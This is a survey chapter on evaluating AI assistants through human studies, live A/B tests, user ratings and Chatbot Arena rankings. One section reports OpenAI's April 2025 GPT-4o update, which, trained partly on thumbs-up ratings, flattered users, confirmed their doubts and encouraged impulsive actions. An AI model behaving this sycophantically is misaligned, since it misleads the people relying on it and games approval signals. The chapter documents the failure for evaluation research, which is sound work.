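Raman and colleagues point out that the total for the task assumptions does not depend on their order. That holds as long as the human decision comes last. In the published figures, people kept 34 of every 64 right suggestions, or 53%. If they had also kept 53% of the right answers to the doctors' full text, their score would have been about 50%. The decision would then account for 45 points, and the wording and the turns together for 16.

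Developers need the published order to learn how close a benchmark without human decisions can come to real use. To improve the product, they might instead ask how much each change in people's behavior would help. On the same assumption, the success rate would rise from 34% to about 50% if people described their symptoms as completely as the doctors did, or to 64% if they instead adopted every right suggestion. Raman and colleagues present the breakdown as an illustration from a single trial and do not expect the numbers to carry over to others.

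### Benchmark questions in conversation

Medical scenarios differ from ordinary benchmark questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the interaction rather than the subject. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed that difference by using 396 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement.

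Workers recruited through Prolific answered three questions alone and nine with the help of an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Half of them had to try each of the nine questions alone before consulting the chatbot, and the others could consult it at once. Everyone received $5 plus $0.10 for each correct answer. The published dataset has 7,336 conversations, including some from pilot studies that the main analysis leaves out.

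Chang and colleagues also tested the models alone, using two methods. The usual benchmark method requires the model to reply with only the letter of an option. The free-text method gives the model the question and options without further instructions, and GPT-4o extracts the chosen option from the reply. Over ten combinations of model and subject, the letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores differed by 10. Switching to free text, which requires no participants, thus removed about half of the prediction error, probably because a chatbot's users also see its working and explanations.

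The remaining error still matters for choosing a model. In free-text testing, GPT-4o beat Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points. People using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than those using Llama when they could consult the chatbot immediately, and 5 points more accurate when they first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between an expensive model and one small enough to run on a phone could reasonably decide differently after seeing the results for users.

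In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People caught more of the model's errors when they used Llama, the weaker model. Users were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions with Llama and 15% with GPT-4o.

Scores for individual questions were even harder to predict. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. The small number of human answers per question does not explain this low correlation, because Chang and colleagues calculated that it would be between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with the model had the same chance of success on each question as the model alone. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on the group.

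Only 34% of conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question almost word for word, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. To find out what went wrong in the others, Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which users of GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly in all 50 tests alone. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Users had often asked a related question instead or left out a fact that the mathematics problem needed.

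The two kinds of failure therefore occurred in different proportions than in the medical trial, where people discarded about half of the right suggestions. People can copy an arithmetic answer easily, but they have to choose from a list of possible illnesses. In both studies, though, much of the loss occurred because the model never received the question the researchers had in mind.

The chatbot still helped people. When they answered first alone and then with the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

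Chang and colleagues used the conversations to build a better simulated user. They trained GPT-4o on real conversations about 60% of the questions to imitate the messages people wrote and the answers they chose, then tested it on the other 40%. The table compares how well it and other methods predicted users' accuracy. The error is the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy on a question, in percentage points.

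| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | Llama 3.1 8B: correlation | Llama 3.1 8B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Before training, the simulated user greatly overestimated people's success because it did not make their mistakes. Training corrected much of this error, but the trained simulator was only slightly better than the free-text method at predicting the accuracy of Llama's users. Training also required thousands of real conversations, and Chang and colleagues tested the simulator only on questions from the same five subjects.

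### Trials in which people did better with a model

Models have improved people's results in medical trials too, especially for less experienced clinicians. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model were right, and none of the others were.

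*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in decisions about treating strokes. Several components built on language models worked together to advise physicians. The share of correct decisions rose substantially among junior specialists and nonspecialists, but the smaller improvement among experts was not statistically significant. Experts had less room to improve because they were already right more often.

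Trials of GPT-4 with physicians have produced mixed results. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Physicians using GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises a later trial, in which Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case.

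| Users and task | Without a model (%) | With a model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public, naming a relevant condition (Bean and colleagues) | a little under 50 | under 34.5 |
| Physicians, diagnostic reasoning (*Augmentation or erosion*) | 74 | 76 |
| Medical students, correct first diagnosis (*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*) | 32.4 | 77.5 |
| Junior stroke specialists, treatment (*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*) | 66.7 | 83.3 |
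| Nonspecialists, stroke treatment (*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*) | 60.0 | 84.6 |

The studies differ in model, task and scoring, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest when a model is likely to help its users. The students and physicians worked from written cases and were trained to know which facts matter, so they should leave out less information when prompting the model than a layperson describing a headache. A model's help is also more useful when people would otherwise fail, as with a rare disease, than when a web search already leads them to the answer.

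How people work with the model may also matter. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with physicians on a diagnosis. The team designed it in response to the finding that physicians with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, physicians in the trial did better with the model than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not do better than the model alone. Bokov and colleagues also cite reviews from 2026 that pool many trials and find that clinicians with a language model outperform clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures, although the size of the benefit varies widely and some of the pooled studies have a substantial risk of bias.

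A physician's opinion can also change a model's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models from five developers on published hospital cases, in simulations where a clinician shared a list of possible diagnoses or a plan. The models' later answers changed in response, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Testing a model alone does not measure this effect. AI advice can also influence clinicians. Bokov and colleagues describe an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

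### Seven weeks with a nutrition chatbot

In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot changed what people ate, whereas the trials described so far scored answers to written tasks. They started with a rule-based program that reads a user's food diary and comments on it in fixed sentences, then added two features based on Llama 3 8B. One rewords the fixed sentences to make them less repetitive, and the other offers support to people struggling with their diet.

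Both features had done well offline. Twenty paid workers preferred the reworded message in about 65% of comparisons and found it more natural in 72%. For the support feature, the team trained several models on about 100,000 responses annotated by experts. Llama 3 scored best on two of three automatic measures of similarity to the experts' text. The researchers also read the output and judged Llama 3's replies the most sensible.

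The trial ran from May to June 2024, and 81 people completed it. They logged their meals daily and used either the original program, the program with rewording, or the program with rewording and support. Between the first week and the last, the group with both features moved 3.3 percentage points closer to its calorie target, compared with 0.6 for the group using the original program. Almost none of the differences, including this one, were statistically significant.

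The researchers compared three pairs of groups on eleven outcomes and found two significant differences. The full version of the chatbot did better than the version with rewording alone on carbohydrate intake, and better than the original on the number of days people used the chatbot. With 33 comparisons at the 5% level, one or two significant results are expected by chance. The chatbot also offered the support feature every Friday, which by itself gives people a reason to open it on one more day.

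The null result from 81 people leaves open whether language models can help with diet. With about 27 people per group, a simple comparison of two groups reliably detects only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a change in eating habits. The version in the trial also had weaknesses unrelated to the language model's writing. The rule-based part often misinterpreted typing errors and dates, and the support feature had no access to the user's food diary, so its advice was generic. One participant complained that a comforting remark about snacking could encourage unhealthy habits. The offline tests had measured whether the sentences were natural and close to what an expert would write, which does not ensure that they help a particular person eat differently.

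### Different judges of the same care plans

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, show how much the result of a trial can depend on who judges it. They worked in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who have three years of training and often treat patients where no physician is available. For each of 660 patients in early 2025:

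1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. GPT-4 commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient.
4. The physician then graded the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

The fourth step is unusual because reviewers normally see only the written record, which omits any symptom the health worker missed. Each patient has a plan from before and after the advice, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison.

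The health workers liked the advice. They changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported after 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered this by 0.9 points, which is well within the margin of error. The revised plans left out a needed medicine or instruction slightly less often, by 2 to 3 points, but included more tests of little use. (A software fault meant that the physicians had not seen the plans in random order during the first weeks, so these grades come from the later patients only.)

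Academic physicians then reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients, chosen because the on-site physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large change after revision. They judged that the advice reduced errors by 15.8 points, while the on-site physicians saw a reduction of 3.6 points for the same patients, which was not significant. Much of the disagreement concerned people with untreated high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians may have been better judges of long-term risk, or the on-site physicians may have known that the patient would not follow the treatment.

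The researchers used laboratory tests as a standard that did not depend on either group's opinion. They tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered a test. After the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. Of the 27 anaemia tests that the advice added, one was positive, although about 11% of the patients screened had anaemia. The advice did not significantly increase the number of cases found or improve treatment for the three conditions.

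To explain the small effect, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. There were about 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those were improvements by this standard. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing good advice, much like members of the public in the British trial.

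Missing information explained only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the symptoms with the physician's and ran the model again, its advice on tests improved somewhat, but its other advice hardly changed. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and the health workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have taken less care. But this would have affected both the plans they wrote before seeing the advice and those they wrote after.

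### Better decisions and unchanged patient outcomes

AI Consult, developed by the clinic operator Penda Health and OpenAI, checks a clinician's notes in the background and warns of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in Kenya, where the tool affected real treatment. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These results are judgments from written records, the kind that favoured the model in Nigeria, and OpenAI researchers took part in the study.

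A randomised trial then followed patients at 16 of the clinics. According to ReachMD, researchers assigned 52 clinicians to a version of the records system with the tool and 51 to one without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The model was GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). Clinicians with the tool made better decisions and wrote better notes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

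Few primary care patients get worse within two weeks, whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool can prevent little harm. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that detecting a modest improvement in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. The sample-size formula from the previous section gives a similar figure of about 73,000 patients per group to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% in the share who get worse. The number needed would be higher still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Future trials may therefore measure the quality of decisions instead of patients' health. Someone would have to judge those decisions, and the two groups of physicians in Nigeria gave different answers about the same 59 patients.

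## Live use: ratings, logs and A/B tests

In the Kenyan trial, researchers studied a tool while clinicians used it in their ordinary work. Companies that run chat products do something similar with A/B tests, which measure results among the product's actual users. However, the company cannot choose the questions and often never learns whether an answer was right.

### How an A/B test on a chat product works

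1. Choose an outcome, and decide how small a difference is worth detecting.
2. Assign each user at random to version A or version B, and keep them there until the test ends.
3. Run both versions during the same weeks, with everything else identical.
4. Compare the outcome between the two groups of users.

A company could instead randomly assign a version to each conversation, but many effects of an assistant outlast a single conversation. In a product with a memory, what a user told version B would affect version A's replies. A user who notices an error in version B's answers may also check version A's more carefully the next day. If version B's bad answers drive a user away permanently, both versions lose that user, so the test doesn't show the loss as a difference between them.

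Assigning versions by session can work if the outcome can be measured within a single session. The company Arena, which ranks AI models by its website visitors' reactions, does this for agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line). It draws a model at random for each session and records outcomes such as whether the user approved the result of a task. This design could not show which model keeps its users.

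The analysis should count users as well as conversations. Suppose each version of an assistant gets 100 users, and 70 of them like it and have ten conversations each during the test. The other 30 dislike it and have five conversations each with version A before giving up, but only one each with version B. If every conversation counts equally, satisfied users account for 700 of the 850 conversations with A, or 82%, and 700 of the 730 with B, or 96%. Version B looks much better because it drove unhappy users away sooner. Counting each user once gives 70% for both.

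### Choosing the outcome

An A/B test should measure an outcome the company would still want in large amounts. Conversation length is a poor choice for a question-answering system, because users also have long conversations when they struggle to get an answer. The share of users who finish their task is a better measure but harder to observe, so companies often measure ratings or continued use instead.

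A/B tests also track guardrail metrics to catch damage that the main outcome would miss. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests lead to the release of a change that did better, according to *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to keep a guardrail metric, such as the crash rate or user retention, from getting worse. Offline tests had not flagged those problems, but they remain useful for filtering candidates before an A/B test.

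Not all of Spotify's guardrails apply to question answering. A drop in session length is a warning on a music service, but in question answering it may mean that users found what they needed sooner.

### How long to run the test

According to the sample-size formula used earlier for laboratory sessions, a company needs about 38,000 people per version to detect a rise from 40% to 41% in the share of users who return within four weeks. If each version gets 4,000 new people a day, recruitment takes ten days. Two full weeks would be better, because people ask different things at weekends. The company must then wait another four weeks to see whether the last users return, so the whole test takes six weeks.

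Users also react to change itself. People often try a new feature more in its first days than they will later, and some dislike an unfamiliar style until they get used to it. Suppose version B raises the share of active users by 6 percentage points in the first week, 3 in the second, and 1 in the third and fourth. The average over the four weeks is nearly 3 points, but the lasting gain is probably about 1. Plotting the difference by the time since each user first saw the new version shows the decline. Another check is to compare only the newcomers in the two groups, since they had not used the system before.

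Memory can have the opposite effect and make a difference grow. An assistant that adapts to its user has little information in the first week and much more after six months, so a test of a few weeks is weak evidence of how it will perform later. Stored memories also remain after the test ends, so users who had version B may react differently in the next experiment. Randomly assigning users again for each test spreads these users evenly across both versions.

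### What users show without being asked

Most users never rate anything, but the logs record what they do, including the next message they send. In the 2006 study of sessions with a hidden operator, a classifier could often detect a bad answer from the user's next question. Logs are hard to interpret, though, because most behaviour has at least two explanations.

| What the user does | Favourable explanation | Unfavourable explanation |
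|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The answer helped them see what to ask | The answer missed the point |
| Leaves after one answer | The answer was all they needed | They gave up, or believed a wrong answer |
| Returns the next day | The assistant is useful | Yesterday's answer did not work |
| Continues for many turns | The subject interests them | The task is still not done |
| Copies or downloads the result | They will use it | They will have to repair it elsewhere |

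A user's leaving is an especially ambiguous signal. Someone who believes a confident but false answer about a medicine leaves as quickly as someone who got a correct one, and neither rephrases the question. A new version that makes more errors but sounds more confident could therefore reduce rephrasing and shorten conversations, and so look like an improvement. Combining signals helps somewhat. For example, a user who leaves and then asks the same question two days later probably did not get an answer the first time.

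Arena ranks agents using such signals. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks. For each task, it checks the approve and disapprove buttons, whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages, and what happens when the user corrects the agent. It also records technical faults, such as a call to a tool that does not exist.

Arena has had to revise its definitions, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* records. Until 30 September 2026, the "steerability" score measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. An agent that made mistakes in 40 of 100 tasks and fixed 36 of them would score 90%, while an agent that made 5 mistakes and fixed 4 would score only 80%, even though it needed far fewer corrections and left fewer mistakes unfixed. Arena now scores every turn it can judge, so agents also get credit for getting things right the first time.

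It made a similar change in October to its measure of failed commands, which had ignored sessions without failures. A language model now classifies which failures were the agent's fault, so the doubts about model judges apply to part of this ranking too. Many models' scores shifted after the October change, although the models themselves were the same.

### Ratings from the few who rate

Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The average of these ratings is misleading if satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in how often they press them. Let $s$ be the share of users who are satisfied, $r_1$ the share of satisfied users who leave a rating, and $r_0$ the share of dissatisfied users who do. If everyone rates honestly, the observed satisfaction is

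$$\frac{s\,r_1}{s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0}$$

Suppose versions A and B each have 10,000 users and satisfy 70% of them, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating. Among dissatisfied users, 3% rate version A and 2% rate version B.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Ratings from satisfied users (1%) | 70 | 70 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ratings from dissatisfied users (3% and 2%) | 90 | 60 |
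| Observed satisfaction | 70/160 = 44% | 70/130 = 54% |

Version B appears to be 10 points better, and both figures are far below the true 70%. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but it doesn't prevent this, because people decide whether to rate after they have seen the answer, so the two groups of raters can differ. An apologetic tone in version B might stop some annoyed users from complaining.

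More data makes the false conclusion look more certain. With 10,000 users per version, the gap is 1.7 times its standard error, which a careful analyst would call inconclusive. With 100,000, it is 5.4 times its standard error and seems beyond doubt. A worse version can also score higher. If version B satisfied only 65% of its users, its observed satisfaction would be 65 out of 135, or 48%, still above version A's 44%.

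A difference in how many people rate each version is a warning sign, and here 1.6% of version A's users rated it, compared with 1.3% of version B's. Even equal response rates would not prove that the ratings are sound. Only 160 of version A's 10,000 users rated it, so without assumptions about the rest, its true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.1%. The best remedy is to survey a random sample of users and get most of them to answer, which narrows that range. Surveys interrupt users and take up their time, so companies can run them only occasionally.

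### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval might be the wrong thing to measure, even if every rating is honest. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks and reached users.

Before a release, the company ran offline tests, including mathematics, coding, personality and chat. Staff with long experience of the models then talked to the new version at length, and safety tests followed. A small number of users then received the update in an A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

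The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. They did not name sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and the vague doubts of a few testers, and it decided to launch the update.

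The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, so the model learned to produce replies that users approve of. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In some cases the product's memory of the user made the flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

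Part of the A/B test therefore measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a test, whether or not its replies have become more useful. Thumbs ratings can show that a model has become rude or slow, but they are a poor check on one that pleases people too much. Someone whose business plan the assistant has just praised is likely to press thumbs-up, and may not learn for months, if ever, that the plan was bad.

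The timing of feedback also matters. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of, as they apparently did within days once everyone had the update. It helps less when users keep enjoying the flattery, so someone also has to decide what a good reply is, independently of users' approval, and write a test for it.

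OpenAI promised several changes of this kind. It would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results look good. It would also give more weight to expert testers' impressions and release some updates first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback. OpenAI announced these changes within days of the failure, and the account contains no evidence of how well they worked. It also gives no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the flattering version.

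### Chatbot Arena

Companies rarely publish their A/B tests, but Chatbot Arena is a large public source of live judgments. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became the company Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot influence it. The visitor also does not have to score the answers.

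Visitors compare only two models at a time, and some models meet stronger opponents than others, so a simple share of wins would be unfair. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that it beats model $m'$ with probability

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model X beat Y in 75 of 100 votes and Y beat Z in 60 of 90, with no votes comparing X and Z. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the strengths of X and Y differ by $\ln 3$ and those of Y and Z by $\ln 2$. The differences add up to $\ln 6$, so the predicted odds of X beating Z are 6 to 1, a win rate of 86%. Published scores are the strengths multiplied by about 174, plus a constant, so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1,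 as in chess ratings.

The formula assumes that a model has one strength for all questions, which is only roughly true. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 questions from each of several topics, with another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions visitors ask. They expected visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. The conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most votes were on single answers.

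To check the votes, graduate students fact-checked and judged a sample of the same answer pairs without knowing which model had written each answer. Visitors agreed with the students on 73% to 83% of the pairs, and the students agreed with one another on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students chose GPT-4 Turbo over a small Llama 2 model in 87% to 89% of cases, compared with 81% for visitors, so the votes ranked these two models correctly but understated the gap between them.

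### The criticism and the reply

AI companies soon cited their leaderboard rankings in announcements, which gave them a reason to optimise for the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused its operators of letting a few large companies optimise for it. Several of these critics worked at Cohere, whose models appear on the leaderboard.

Their main complaint was that companies could test many unreleased versions anonymously and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. If $N$ versions have measured strengths $\hat\xi_1, \dots, \hat\xi_N$, each with some random error, then

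$$E\big[\max(\hat\xi_1, \dots, \hat\xi_N)\big] > E[\hat\xi_k]$$

for versions that are equally good, because the highest score is likely to be one that benefited from luck. With an error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the best of ten identical versions scores about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

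The operators, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that they had published this policy in March 2024. They also pointed out, correctly, that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. This does not answer the objection, because a company that always publishes the higher of two noisy scores gains on average, here by about 6 points, even when the two are statistically indistinguishable.

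LMArena's stronger argument was that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If a model gains 15 points by luck from 2,000 votes before its release and then receives 6,000 unselected votes, its advantage falls to about 4 points. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that the larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Those larger figures deserve little weight anyway, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

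Even when new votes are collected, private testing still helps companies find the version that voters like best. LMArena considers this a service because it helps companies identify their best models, but that depends on whether voters' preferences match quality in other uses. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had released a different version to the public.

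The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their experiment, training on Arena conversations raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a fixed set of questions taken from the site. LMArena replied that a model judged the answers, with no human votes, so the experiment does not show that scores on the live site would rise as much. The experiment does show that a company with more of the site's data can fit its models more closely to the site's questions.

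### The ranking in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' recommendations. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after their release, and it has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, adds a public list of the models it has retired. But developers may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version before the test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked for all such scores to be published.

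In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts to compare two models. These comparisons start from an existing conversation, so they test dialogue better than a single opening question does. They also introduced new biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate its size and remove it from the models' scores.

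Arena also added a ranking to account for visitors who overlook false statements. It has labelled more than 2 million factual claims in its conversations and combines these labels with the votes, giving factuality a weight of 25%. When this ranking appeared in July 2026, users had to switch it on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains, so the ranking most people saw still reflected only preference.

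By June 2026 the site had collected more than 82 million votes, according to Arena. The top scores are very close. In the text ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, reported by 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, followed by two other Gemini 4 models with 1520 and 1513. By the formula, the 14-point lead of first place over third means winning 52% of comparisons. Even the model in joint eighteenth place, with 1490 points, would win about 45% of its comparisons with the leader. In early September, 凤凰网 listed margins of error of 4 and 5 points for the top two models, which were 2 points apart.

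A few votes can decide such close races. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched for the votes that most influenced an earlier ranking and found that removing 2 of 57,477 changed the leader. First place is therefore weak evidence of which leading model a buyer should choose. The result does not discredit the ranking as a whole, because the top two models were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart and the search looked for the worst case.

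First place on Arena is valuable to AI companies, and the ranking has become a business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. Arena earns this money by selling analyses to businesses and AI model developers, including companies whose products it ranks.

### What live tests cannot do

No company can repeat a live test exactly, because users and their expectations change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured this change using 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

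The rise also appeared among repeat visitors, so new, more critical users cannot explain all of it. However, Chen and colleagues identified visitors by network address, which several people may share. They controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, but the records do not contain the questions themselves, and people may have begun to ask harder ones in ways that these labels miss. Whatever the cause, a company that measured one version in January and an equally good one in July would see a dissatisfaction rate about 10 points higher for the July version.

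Comparisons made at the same time were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes in each pair, counting only votes with a winner, showed no trend. Dissatisfaction also rose by a similar amount for most models. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company can use the same idea by keeping an old version running for a small random group of users and comparing every new version with it.

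A company also can't safely use a live test to find out whether a version is dangerous, because any harm in the test happens to real people. Testing on a small share of users limits the number affected, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even a 1% test would reach 5 million people. A small test may also miss rare harm. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a test with 50,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such case. When one does occur, a pleased user may give it a thumbs-up. Estimating the result from logs, as described earlier, exposes nobody to the new version but works only for cautious changes.

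Outsiders usually cannot check the results of live evaluations. An A/B test's data belong to the company and contain private conversations, so even an honest company has good reasons not to publish them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena among the evaluators that hide at least part of their process. Arena now publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so others can test the method. But they cannot recompute the current scores, because Arena has not released all the votes, and they cannot see how many private versions a company tried before the one it announced.

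## Studies that combine offline and online evaluation

Offline and online tests have largely opposite weaknesses, but few researchers use both: only 6 of the 42 systems in the survey by Biancofiore and colleagues had offline and online evaluation. Those who do have four main reasons:

- **Filtering.** An offline test removes weak candidates before anyone has to use them.
- **Missing measurements.** People can judge qualities that no dataset records.
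- **Calibration.** People's judgments show how far an offline score is off, and can correct it.
- **New data.** Live sessions supply conversations for later offline tests.

### Measuring what no dataset records

Biancofiore and colleagues describe two systems whose developers involved people in the evaluation because of what they wanted to measure. Peking University's *An Interactive Mechanism to Improve Question Answering* (2019) presents IMPROVE-QA, a framework for systems that look up answers in a knowledge graph (a database of facts about linked entities). The user gives feedback on a few of the system's original answers. IMPROVE-QA uses this feedback to refine the query and to extend a dictionary of paraphrases that helps with later questions.

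The developers tested IMPROVE-QA on the public knowledge graphs Freebase and DBpedia. The survey reports that 300 college students took part in the evaluation, which measured how performance changed as participants gave more hints. A program could simulate the users by comparing each answer with the reference answer, but unlike people, it would never misread an answer or overlook an error.

Shin, Ushiku and Harada (2018), in *Customized Image Narrative Generation via Interactive Visual Question Generation and Answering*, built a system that asks a user questions about a picture and then writes a description that reflects the interests in the answers. They used BLEU to score how natural the text was. Up to 3,000 workers rated qualities such as diversity, attractiveness and expressiveness, which are hard to simulate or score automatically, according to the survey. A stored caption is a poor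 reference for these qualities because the system is meant to give different users different descriptions of the same picture. However, the workers could not judge whether a description matched a particular user's interests, which only that user can do.

### ClariQ: an offline stage, then people

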